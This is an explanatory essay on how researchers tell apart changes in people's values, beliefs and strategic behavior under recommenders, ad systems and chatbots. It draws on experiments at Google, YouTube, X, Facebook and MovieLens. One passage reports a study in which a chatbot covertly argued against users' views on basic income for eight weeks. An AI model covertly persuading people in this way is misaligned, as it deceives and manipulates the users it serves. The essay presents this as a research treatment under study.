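Schleef then gave participants $1 and let them pay 2 cents per percentage point to change the odds of getting each algorithm in ten final rounds. On average, people paid 14 cents toward the algorithm that served them better, which raised its chance from 50% to 57%. Judging by the payouts alone, nobody should have paid, because paying was worthwhile only if the two algorithms differed in value by more than $2, and they never did. The amount people paid was almost unrelated to how much better they had done with the first algorithm. Their payments suggest that they sensed a difference between the algorithms, but not that they understood how much it was worth.

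### How much of a change is strategy

Experiments that vary what people are told about a learning system can show that people behave strategically, but not how much of a particular change in behavior strategy explains. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform whose new algorithm gets more likes than the old one. Users may prefer its recommendations, or they may like them less and be using the like button to steer the algorithm toward something else. The platform can't work out which is happening, or in what proportion, from knowing that people behaved strategically with a music player for ten minutes.

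The effect of a description depends partly on what people already believed, so telling someone that the algorithm uses likes will do little if she already assumed it did. In the music experiment, reading about likes reduced the share of people who rated no more than one song from 15% to 4%, but didn't significantly change the share who rated very many. Cen and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users of the buttons already assumed that the algorithm was tracking them. Averages can also hide opposite strategies, such as when one person likes more songs than she enjoys and another likes fewer.

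A description also has no effect on people who don't believe it. Suppose that strategy explains the listener's entire fall from finishing 73% of pop songs to 38%, and the service announces that it has stopped learning from her. If she believes the announcement, *s* goes from −1.5 to 0 and she returns to 73%. If she thinks there is an even chance that it is still learning, *s* goes only to −0.75 and she finishes 56%. An analyst who assumed she believed the announcement would attribute the missing 17 points to her taste or her opinion of the songs. If she doesn't believe it at all, she will stay at 38%, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that strategy played no part in the fall.

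Researchers can ask participants afterward what they understood. Cox and colleagues, for example, asked whether their chatbot was designed to remember conversations. But someone who has read that a chatbot will forget her can give the expected answer and still suspect that it keeps a record. Here that suspicion would have been correct, because the researchers logged every conversation to fix technical problems and count words.

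## Control groups and withdrawal of the adaptive system

An operator that can't count on people to believe an announcement can instead give the system to some people and withhold it from others. This also helps show whether the recommender caused the listener's change, which her example left open. She finished 73% of pop songs before it arrived and 38% after, but a run of weak releases may have come out in the same weeks. Suppose the service had given the recommender to a random half of its listeners. If both halves started at 73% and the half without it now finishes 70%, the recommender accounts for 32 points of the 35-point drop.

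The comparison doesn't show how the recommender caused the difference. Its users may value pop less (*v* in the listener's equation), expect worse songs (*q*) or be trying to steer it (*s*), and the control group differs from them in all three. The two halves also hear different songs. If the recommender plays worse pop, its users will skip more without having changed. To find out whether the people have changed, the service has to put both halves back on the same system and see whether they still behave differently.

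### How Google measured what people learn from ads

Google's engineers met this problem with search ads. People who have seen many poor ads tend to stop clicking on them, which the engineers call ads blindness, and people who have seen good ones may click more readily. In an ordinary A/B test, one random group gets version A of a page and another gets version B. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that this isn't enough to measure learning, because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks at once, and this immediate effect is often much larger. The immediate effect also drifts with the seasons and changes to the site, and they found it "basically impossible" to correct for the drift with statistical models.

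After an A/B test, researchers can give both groups version A for a while, a phase called the post-period. Since everyone now sees the same thing, any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw earlier. Researchers run a similar phase before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, and a test can take months. To follow the learning as it happens, Google adds another group that also gets version B but has new members every day. The engineers draw them at random from a large pool of users who otherwise see version A. (Strictly, they draw cookies, the small files that identify a browser.) Each day, the long-term group and the one-day group both see version B, but only the long-term group is used to it.

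Here are some invented figures for clicks per 100 searches after three months, where version B shows more ads.

| | Shown few ads today (A) | Shown many ads today (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Used to few ads | 10 | 12 |
| Used to many ads | 8 | 9.6 |

On the first day of the test, the extra ads raise clicks from 10 to 12. Three months later, the long-term group clicks 9.6 times to the control group's 10, so the extra ads now reduce clicks. With only those two groups, an analyst couldn't tell whether people had learned to ignore the ads or the extra ads had become worse. The one-day group sees the same ads and still clicks 12 times, so the ads have not become worse. In the post-period, the long-term group clicks 8 times to the control group's 10. By either measure, three months of heavy advertising made people a fifth less likely to click.

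Google applied the daily comparison to ten changes in the number and ranking of its ads. People's willingness to click rose or fell toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this benefited both users and the business.

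The link with ad quality suggests that people formed beliefs about the ads. Someone whose last few clicks led to useless pages has reason to expect the next one to do the same. But she may instead have stopped looking at that part of the page out of habit, without any opinion about the ads. Google loses the click either way, so it didn't need to know which explanation was right.

### Systems that remember

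A recommender poses an extra difficulty because it learns too. In *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) note that the effect of a change can vary over time as users learn about it. The effect can also vary because the system's personalization changes. They show that the comparison with a daily re-randomized group is biased when there is personalization.

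After two months, the service has a record of the listener skipping pop and chooses her songs to match. Someone who joins the recommender for one day has no such record. The two use the same recommender but hear different songs, so a difference between them may come from her profile rather than from her. A post-period has the same problem if the service keeps the profiles. Munro and colleagues therefore propose experiments that intervene in the personalization. For instance, the service might clear everyone's history before comparing the two groups.

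### Bots that stand in for users

Researchers can also use bots, which have no tastes to change, to see how much of the change lies in the system. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used them to study partisan videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and had four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube then had the same evidence about all four.

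One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. Each of the others followed a fixed rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, many of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels, although far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the most partisan people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, at least since the 2019 algorithm change, have if anything a moderating effect. They use "preference" to mean the difference between what the person watched and what the rule-following bot watched.

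That label is too strong if a preference must come from the person's values alone. The gap covers everything that led her away from the recommendations, including links from friends, habit and her opinion of which channels tell the truth. Earlier recommendations may have shaped all of these, since the recommender had probably been serving her long before the recorded history began. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan content than the bots did. They read such a burst as a sign that the person's preferences had changed, but a big news story or a new belief could also produce one.

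The bots provide better evidence about the recommender. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a moderate viewer had watched. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer history. These results give some idea of how long a post-period must last before old profiles stop affecting recommendations. However, the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might react differently to viewing at normal speed.

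### What can outlast the system

Suppose the streaming service withdraws its recommender, clears the profiles and plays both groups the same songs. The control group finishes 73% of the pop songs and the former users finish 55%. If the former users believe that nothing is learning from them, they have no reason to steer the recommendations. They may still expect filler, they may like pop less, or they may have got used to skipping early, as the people in Treiman's experiments kept rejecting unfair offers after the AI training had ended.

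It helps to keep observing the former users, because someone with a false belief about the songs should revise it as she hears good ones, and a pointless habit should weaken. If the former users are back at 73% after a month, their values probably haven't changed permanently, though they may have changed for a while. A taste for jazz that a listener acquired over two months with the recommender might fade over two months without it. If they are still at 55%, the cause remains uncertain, because a listener who skips after five seconds never hears the chorus that would change her mind.

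Lin (2024) reports an experiment in which some people who had never used an ad blocker were asked to install one, and some who already had one were asked to remove it. After the experiment, both groups were more likely than their control groups to keep the new arrangement. Inertia could explain this, since leaving a browser alone takes no effort, but the effect was larger for the people who had installed a blocker, which Lin takes as evidence that inertia isn't the whole explanation. Perhaps the new users discovered how much they liked browsing without ads, whereas the former users already knew what ads were like. If so, the new users learned something about an option and their values stayed the same.

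### Long-term effects from short tests

A test of several months is expensive, so researchers try to predict lasting effects from shorter ones. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, use the fact that people enter a test on different days. On day 10, someone who joined on day 1 has had nine more days of exposure than someone who has just joined. On day 12, the same is true of someone who joined on day 3. Comparing the two groups in each pair gives an estimate of what nine days of exposure do. Averaging these estimates, with more weight on the precise ones, gives a better estimate than any one pair.

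The researchers then fit a curve to the effect after *t* days,

*f*(*t*) = γ + α·exp(−β*t*),

in which γ is the level where the effect eventually settles. In the example with search ads, the extra ads at first gain 2 clicks per 100 searches and finally lose 0.4, so γ is −0.4 and α is 2.4. If β is 0.05, the ads still gain about 0.8 clicks after two weeks. A company that stopped there without fitting the curve would keep them. The fitted value of γ is only as good as the assumption that learning follows this kind of curve, since nobody has yet observed the later months.

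Simionato and colleagues added artificial effects to two weeks of click data from 41,768 users and tested the method on the result. Its confidence intervals were about half as wide as those from Google's daily comparison. They also simulated a streaming service that drives some users away by putting an ad between streams. Clicks per active user rose in the first week and then returned almost to their original level, but the service lost clicks overall because fewer users remained.

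Departures can also make tastes appear to change. Suppose half of a service's 100 listeners finish 80% of pop songs and the other half finish 40%, for an average of 60%. If a new recommender annoys 25 of the less keen listeners into leaving, the average among the rest rises to 67%. An analyst might conclude that people were coming to like pop, although the remaining listeners behave as they did before.

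### Nine years without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has withheld ads from a random 0.5% of its users, who don't know they are in a control group. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 53,166 people from 13 countries in 2022, including users from this group and users who saw ads. They used choices with real money at stake to measure how much users would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month.

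The median value people placed on Facebook was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A value learner that inferred value from time spent would conclude that ads had made Facebook noticeably less valuable to people, which the direct measurement does little to support. However, that measurement couldn't have detected a difference much below 10%, and some people may find ads useful enough to make up for the annoyance.

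The study doesn't show whether nine years of ads changed anyone. One group was still seeing ads when the researchers measured its behavior, so the 9.4% combines the effect of current ads with whatever people had learned from earlier ones. This is like comparing 10 with 9.6 in the table of search clicks. Facebook would have to hide the ads from some long-exposed users for a while to separate the two effects.

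Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82% of Facebook's ads, and time on the platform rose by 6%. People in Facebook's group without ads spend about 10% more time there than people with ads. Years of adaptation could explain the 4-point difference, but so could the ads that the extension left in place or the way participants were recruited. The 1,810 users had agreed to install the extension, so they may not resemble Facebook users in general.

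### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added others. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this option and was run without the company's help. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

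Before the study, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and of switching it off for algorithmic users. The table gives each effect in percentage points, relative to similar users who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
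|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own side than toward the other. The estimates for switching it on are rough because they come from only 1,206 people. The 4.7-point effect on policy priorities, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

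Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. People new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. If they had turned the algorithm off at that point, much of what it had introduced them to would have stayed in their feeds.

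When a person's behavior stays different after an adaptive system is withdrawn, the cause may be what the system left in their account. If a music recommender has filled a listener's saved playlists with jazz, she might keep playing jazz after the recommender is withdrawn because jazz is what comes up, and go back to pop if someone restored her old playlists. A study that uses the period after withdrawal to detect changes in people has to reset follow lists and playlists as well as the algorithm.

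The experiment on X didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so the evidence for persistence is indirect. It comes from comparing people who had been using the chronological feed with people who had been using the algorithmic one. The chronological users had chosen to leave the default feed, and they were somewhat older and better educated. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it. A more direct test would give the algorithm to people who had never used it and then withdraw it from a random half.

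### A null result from Facebook and Instagram

The findings from X complicate an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the 2023 study, these users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

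The participants had been using the feed algorithm before the study began, so the study showed only that removing it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect, but switching it on did. If an algorithm changes people's views early on and the change lasts, removing it later will have no effect, just as if it had never influenced anyone.

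Experiments in which people quit a platform entirely are consistent with this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. Deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while switching to a chronological feed doesn't. Still, Facebook's algorithm may have had no political effect. The experiment on X covers one platform in one summer, and X's algorithm favored one political side.

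### Whether the attitudes that moved are beliefs or values

It isn't obvious what changed in the people who became more conservative on X. Someone who moves crime up her list of priorities may have come to believe that crime is rising. She may have the same beliefs but care more about order and less about, say, health care. Or crime may be on her mind because she has read about it every day.

The answers about the investigations of Donald Trump are also hard to classify. Participants could call the investigations contrary to the rule of law or an attempt to stop his campaign. Both answers depend heavily on what a person thinks the prosecutors did and why. If the algorithm showed people different claims about that, their opinion of the investigations could change while their view of how prosecutors should behave stayed the same.

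Party identification didn't change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary by the University of St. Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. This is only weak evidence that the algorithm mainly affected beliefs, because someone can remain a Republican all her life while her reasons for being one change completely. To apply the working criterion, researchers would have to give both groups the same information about crime, Ukraine and the investigations, then see whether their answers still differed.

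### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A chat assistant can argue with people as well as select what they see. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chat platform and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and some of their users finished the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

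The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Comparing randomly assigned groups averages the effect over everyone, including people the treatment didn't reach. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues divide the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on the people it reached. The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as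 people whose topics gave it few, but their opinions changed no more.

The effect appears to have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. Velez and colleagues caution that these groups weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison isn't reliable causal evidence.

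A smaller experiment on the same platform tested persistence more directly. In the third week, before the main study began, some users got a chatbot that presented social media favorably, and others got a balanced one. The researchers paid both groups to discuss the subject. The favorable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101, about 60% of the original effect. The researchers measured the larger effect of the open conversation about basic income immediately after the conversation, and it may well have shrunk later too.

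The measure of attitudes mixes beliefs and values. Participants were asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is close to a question about values. They were also asked about their support for $1,500 a month, and someone could change her answer to that because she heard the program would cost less than she had thought. An argument that changed only the second answer would probably have changed a belief, but the index combines the answers, so it can't be used to tell which one changed.

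The covert arguments also made users more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it after the study. The number of messages they sent over the eight weeks didn't differ significantly from the other groups', so an operator watching only message counts would have missed that people's opinion of the chatbot had got worse.

### Where control groups fail

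People in different groups may influence each other. If listeners with the recommender share playlists with friends who don't have it, the control group hears some of the recommender's choices too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The comparison also misses changes that affect both groups equally. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers or publishers respond. Similarly, if musicians shorten their introductions because the recommender suggests songs with slow openings less often, both groups get the shorter songs, and comparing them won't reveal that effect.

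Control groups often contain people who have already used the adaptive system. If a streaming service removes the recommender for a random half of its longtime users, those users may keep the habits and expectations they formed while using it. The null result from Facebook and Instagram has this problem, which is easy to overlook because the random assignment is sound.

Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the study of X, 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept theirs. If the people who most disliked the algorithm left, those who remained would be more receptive to it than users in general. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have shifted their results and concluded that it didn't explain the findings. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of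 the time. The effects in the table are differences between the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the feed they were given. This keeps the groups comparable but slightly understates the feed's effect on those who used it.

Without random assignment, analysts have to compare people who chose a system with people who didn't. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, note that platforms have faced criticism for experimenting on users with little consent. Letting people choose avoids that objection, but Milli and her coauthors found that estimates based on users' own choices were a poor substitute for randomized experiments on Twitter. Choosing a system is evidence of what a person values or believes. Someone who switches on a jazz recommender was probably growing fond of jazz already, and an analyst who compares her with people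 who left it off may credit the recommender with the change in taste that led her to switch it on.

Once nearly everyone uses a system, there may be no suitable control group. New users haven't been exposed to it, but they tend to be younger or to have avoided it until now, and either difference could explain why they behave differently. Researchers have tried other baselines, such as simulated users without a recommender or, on the film site MovieLens, films that the system didn't recommend to the same person. Facebook avoided part of the problem by setting aside its control group in 2013 and keeping it. But those users still have friends who see the ads, and Facebook's other algorithms have arranged their feeds throughout.

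## Measurements of people's beliefs

Control groups don't show whether a recommender changed people's behavior by changing their beliefs. Researchers can investigate this by asking people what they expect. The listener's log-odds of finishing a song are *v*·*q* + *s*, and her answer to "How much do you think you'll like the next pop song?" measures *q*.

In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Manski (2004) proposed asking people for their beliefs as probabilities, then using those beliefs together with their choices to infer their values. He found the usual assumption of rational expectations implausible for choices such as whether to go to college. Labor economists still disagree about how much a degree raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to know.

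Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. Players who propose how to split $10 often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. But a proposer who cares only about his own money would also offer $5 if he thinks that an offer of $1 has a 10% chance of acceptance, an offer of $2 a 20% chance, and so on. A proposer with the same beliefs who gives equal weight to both players' payoffs would offer about $6.67, so an observer who knows these beliefs can tell the two apart. Knowing the beliefs isn't always enough, because under another set of beliefs in Manski's example both proposers offer $5.

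This method works even if the beliefs are false, as long as they are the ones the person acts on. Suppose the listener's expected quality for pop songs was 1 before the recommender arrived and is 0.5 now. If nothing else had changed, her log-odds would have fallen from 1 to 0.5, and she would finish 62% of pop songs. She finishes 38%. Her lower expectations account for 11 points of the 35-point fall, and the other 24 could come from a change in values, from strategy or from both.

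### Asking people about films they hadn't seen

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues measured beliefs in a field experiment on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. They followed just over 1,000 users for about six months in 2021. For each user, they divided the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into trios with neighboring ranks. They randomly assigned one film in each trio to be available for recommendation, one to an "exposure-only" group and one to a control group.

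On days when users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, users predicted their rating and said how sure they were. The films came from the recommendation and exposure-only groups, but only those in the recommendation group could appear among the site's eight "top picks". Asking about a film also brings it to the user's attention, and the exposure-only group let the researchers measure that effect separately.

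The table gives the chance that a user watched a film during the study. It covers the trios in which the researchers asked about or recommended at least one film. The stricter measure requires evidence that the user watched the film recently, such as a viewing date or an earlier answer that she hadn't seen it. The other measure counts any new rating.

| Group of films | Stricter measure | Any new rating |
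|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

By the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8. Exposure seems to matter more when any rating counts, perhaps because the survey reminded people to rate films they had seen long ago.

### How much of the effect went through beliefs

Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. Aridor and colleagues also compared users' answers before and after a recommendation. On average, recommending a film didn't detectably reduce users' uncertainty about it or bring their expected ratings closer to MovieLens's predictions, but it did both when users had been unsure about the film.

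Even among the least certain users, a recommendation moved the expected rating only about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction and reduced uncertainty by only about 2% of the scale. Each extra star of expected quality went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of watching the film, and going from completely unsure to completely sure went with a rise of about 2 points. By these figures, even if every expected rating moved upward, the two changes together would explain only about 0.1 of the 1.8 points that a recommendation added to the chance of watching.

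The true share could be much larger. The second survey covered only films that users still hadn't watched, so it missed anyone who watched a film right away because of a recommendation. Imprecise answers also make beliefs look less closely related to behavior than they are. Recommendation raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2% to about 5.7%, while exposure had no such effect. The beliefs of users who opened the page moved about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction, but these users chose to look and may have differed from those who didn't.

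*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, concludes that recommendations work more by informing people than by bringing films to their attention, particularly among less experienced users. The behavioral comparison supports this if the extra effect of recommendation is information. But recommended films also appeared on the homepage, so users probably saw them more often than the exposure-only films, and some of the 1.8 points may come from those reminders.

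A general change in values doesn't account for what the measured beliefs leave unexplained here. The researchers randomized films within each user's list, so the same person, with the same values, chose from all three groups of films. If the recommender had made a user fonder of thrillers, she would have watched more thrillers from the control group too, and comparing the groups would have missed the change. To detect it, the researchers would also have needed a group of users without the recommender.

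### Whether people know what they will like

MovieLens later moved the questions to its homepage, and Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) released the answers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. They point out that such data can distinguish someone who avoids a type of film because she is unsure about it from someone who knows she dislikes it, even though their viewing histories look the same.

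People's expectations of how much they will like a film help predict their ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these expectations with the ratings that users gave the films at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and at most 0.59 for the models that the researchers trained. Adding a user's expectation to all the information the models used reduced the squared prediction error by 26%, so users knew things about their own likely reactions that their rating histories didn't reveal.

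However, users ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only about 2% of their 26,020 expectations led to a usable rating. People seldom watch films they expect to dislike, so the data rarely show whether a low expectation was wrong. Likewise, if the listener skips songs because she wrongly expects them to be filler, a study of the songs she finishes would make her expectations look more accurate than they are.

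### Reports that don't move

A change in reported belief is harder to interpret than a single report, because many reports never change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, found out whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

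Across the 7,200 trials, 67.3% of ratings were exactly the same as before. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with those that Bayes' rule would call for. Overall, reports moved by about 0.49 points for each point that the rule required. Among reports that moved at all, the figure was 0.95. An average of about a half therefore doesn't mean that everyone moved halfway. It can also come from some people moving almost all the way while others don't move. (The 0.95 is only descriptive, because selecting reports that moved naturally makes people look more responsive.)

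Some participants never changed their rating in any trial. The results they saw were about as surprising as everyone else's, since the average gap between ratings and outcomes was almost the same. They also didn't already know how accurate the AI was, since their ratings were off by about 30 points on average by the end of a task, compared with 21 for people who had changed their rating at least once.

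An unchanged rating may mean that someone learned nothing, that her opinion changed too little for her to move the slider, or that she stopped paying attention to the question. This ambiguity can mislead an analyst who uses reports to infer values. Suppose the listener's expected quality for pop falls from 1 to −0.5, but she keeps giving the same answer. If the analyst trusts her answer and has ruled out strategy, he will conclude that *v* has fallen from 1 to −0.5, mistaking her unreported change in belief for a loss of interest in pop.

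### What an assistant's answer changes

Researchers can also measure beliefs before and after an assistant answers a question. In Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated statements on a scale from 0% to 100%, read an AI's response and then rated the statements again. Some statements were factual claims, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and others were opinions. The responses varied in how much detail they gave and how confident they sounded.

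People's ratings changed most overall after detailed answers with a moderately confident tone. Highly confident answers also shifted ratings, but were less likely to make people switch sides. A belief can change substantially without such a switch. Someone who goes from 60% to 90% sure of a claim would answer "true" both times, so a log of her answers would show no change, even though her much stronger belief might affect a later choice with more at stake.

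The ratings of factual claims measure beliefs fairly directly, but the ratings of opinions mix beliefs and values, as the answers about basic income did. People sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. An analyst who knows only what the AI wrote might mistake this shift for stubbornness or a deeper disagreement about values.

### Beliefs about how a system learns

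To tell whether the listener is trying to steer the recommender, researchers need to know how she thinks it learns. Her expectations of the songs and her opinion of the recommender's quality aren't enough. The participants in Biswas's experiment reported something closer to an opinion of their AI's quality.

*Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) lists what users think influences YouTube's recommendations, including their own watch history, searches, likes and subscriptions, and what other people watch and comment on. It compares these beliefs with earlier research on "folk theories", users' informal explanations of how an algorithm works. One such theory is that posts appear in Facebook's feed mainly because they have many likes and comments. A user who believes this has little reason to withhold a like to protect her own feed, since one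 like hardly affects a post's popularity, but a user who thinks the feed depends on her personal history does have a reason.

Ana, the invented listener who likes pop, skips it only because she expects that finishing a pop song will fill her feed with more pop. So if someone who skips as often as Ana is sure that her choices don't affect her feed, deliberate strategy can't explain her behavior. If she believes that her choices do affect it, her answer is less informative, because Bea, who no longer likes pop, may also understand how the recommender works and have no interest in steering it.

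Knowing what someone believes about an algorithm isn't enough to predict how she will act on that belief. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, some people act to help an algorithm learn about them and others try to hide information from it, though both groups must think it is learning.

The survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* asks people what they believe about recommenders and whether they have ever interacted with or avoided content to influence their recommendations. But its belief questions concern accuracy and fairness, and it measures behavior by what people remember doing. A stronger test would ask users which actions they think the system records, then check whether the same users change those specific actions. The music experiment came close to this by telling people what the algorithm recorded, but people's own theories may differ from what they are told.

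Someone can accurately report that they aren't trying to influence a system and still behave strategically toward it. In the experiment with the bar, people could reach the strategic position without knowing that the machine was reacting to them.

### Problems with asking

On MovieLens, asking about a film made people slightly more likely to watch it. Questions about how a system learns could have a larger effect, as the privacy panel seems to have had on the students using a simulated ChatGPT. Researchers can measure the effect by asking only a random half of users and comparing the two halves' later behavior.

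People also round their answers. According to Manski, they usually give probabilities to the nearest 5%, except near 0 and 100. MovieLens accepts only half-star steps, so an average change of 0.06 stars could mean that about one user in nine moved one step while the others reported no change. An answer of 50% is especially ambiguous, because the person may think the chances are even or may have no idea. Manski suggests letting people express their doubt by giving a range, such as 30 to 70%. Numbers are still easier to compare than words, since people differ in what they mean by "fairly likely".

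Some answers may be strategic. MovieLens users have little reason to lie, because the site earns nothing from their choices and accurate answers help it recommend films they will enjoy. On a commercial music service, a listener who wants to hear less pop could say she expects to hate the next pop song, hoping the recommender will learn from her answer. The measurement of *q* would then partly reflect *s*.

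People can also report a belief without acting on it. In a 1997 American survey that Manski describes, 15- and 16-year-olds gave themselves, on average, a 20% chance of dying before they turned 20. The historical rate was 0.4%. Someone who really believed the higher figure would have less reason to study for a career, so an analyst who took the answers literally would probably overestimate how much the teenagers who did study valued their future careers. The same teenagers gave mostly sensible answers about other parts of their lives, so the problem may lie in that question.

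Manski accepts that people may be able to state probabilities without using them to make decisions. This is a particular concern with skipping songs, which takes a second and may be mostly habit. When a listener is asked what she expects of the next song, she may think about it for the first time and honestly report an expectation that did not influence her last hundred skips.

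## Stated preferences and counterfactual questions

Researchers who suspect the listener of steering the recommender can ask what she would play if it weren't learning from her. This is a counterfactual query, a question or real choice about a condition that doesn't currently hold. Like switching learning off, it is meant to set *s* in the listener's equation to zero. If she would let pop play under that condition, she has probably been steering.

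The easiest way to find out what a listener would choose if a music service worked differently is to ask her. To answer correctly, she has to imagine that service, know why she skips songs now, and report it honestly. If she is steering the recommender without noticing, she may well get the answer wrong. The alternative is to make the service work that way and let her choose.

### Hypothetical answers and real choices

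People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual values was 1.35, with much higher ratios in some cases. This is a good reason not to assume that people would do what they say they would, though the figure concerns payments and doesn't measure how far people misjudge which songs they would skip.

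The bias does less harm when researchers are measuring a change. Suppose a listener who finishes 73% of pop songs says she finishes 85% before the recommender arrives, and says 85% again some weeks later when asked what she would do if no system were learning from her. If she overstates by the same amount both times, the error cancels and her liking for pop hasn't changed. The error won't cancel if her new friends look down on pop and she is now embarrassed to admit she likes it.

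A real choice has consequences, so people have a reason to get it right. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used such choices to check how well AI agents had learned people's attitudes to risk. Participants picked between lotteries, knowing that one of their picks might be paid out. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that the picks would also be used to score the agents, because participants might then have tried to match what they had told the agents earlier.

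Researchers with no link to the streaming service could offer the listener a pop playlist or a jazz playlist to download for a long flight. She would get the one she picks, and her pick would not affect her feed. This removes her reason to steer the feed but doesn't change her beliefs about the songs, so she may still turn down the pop because she expects filler. Letting her hear the songs first would deal with that. She may also want different music on a flight than she usually does.

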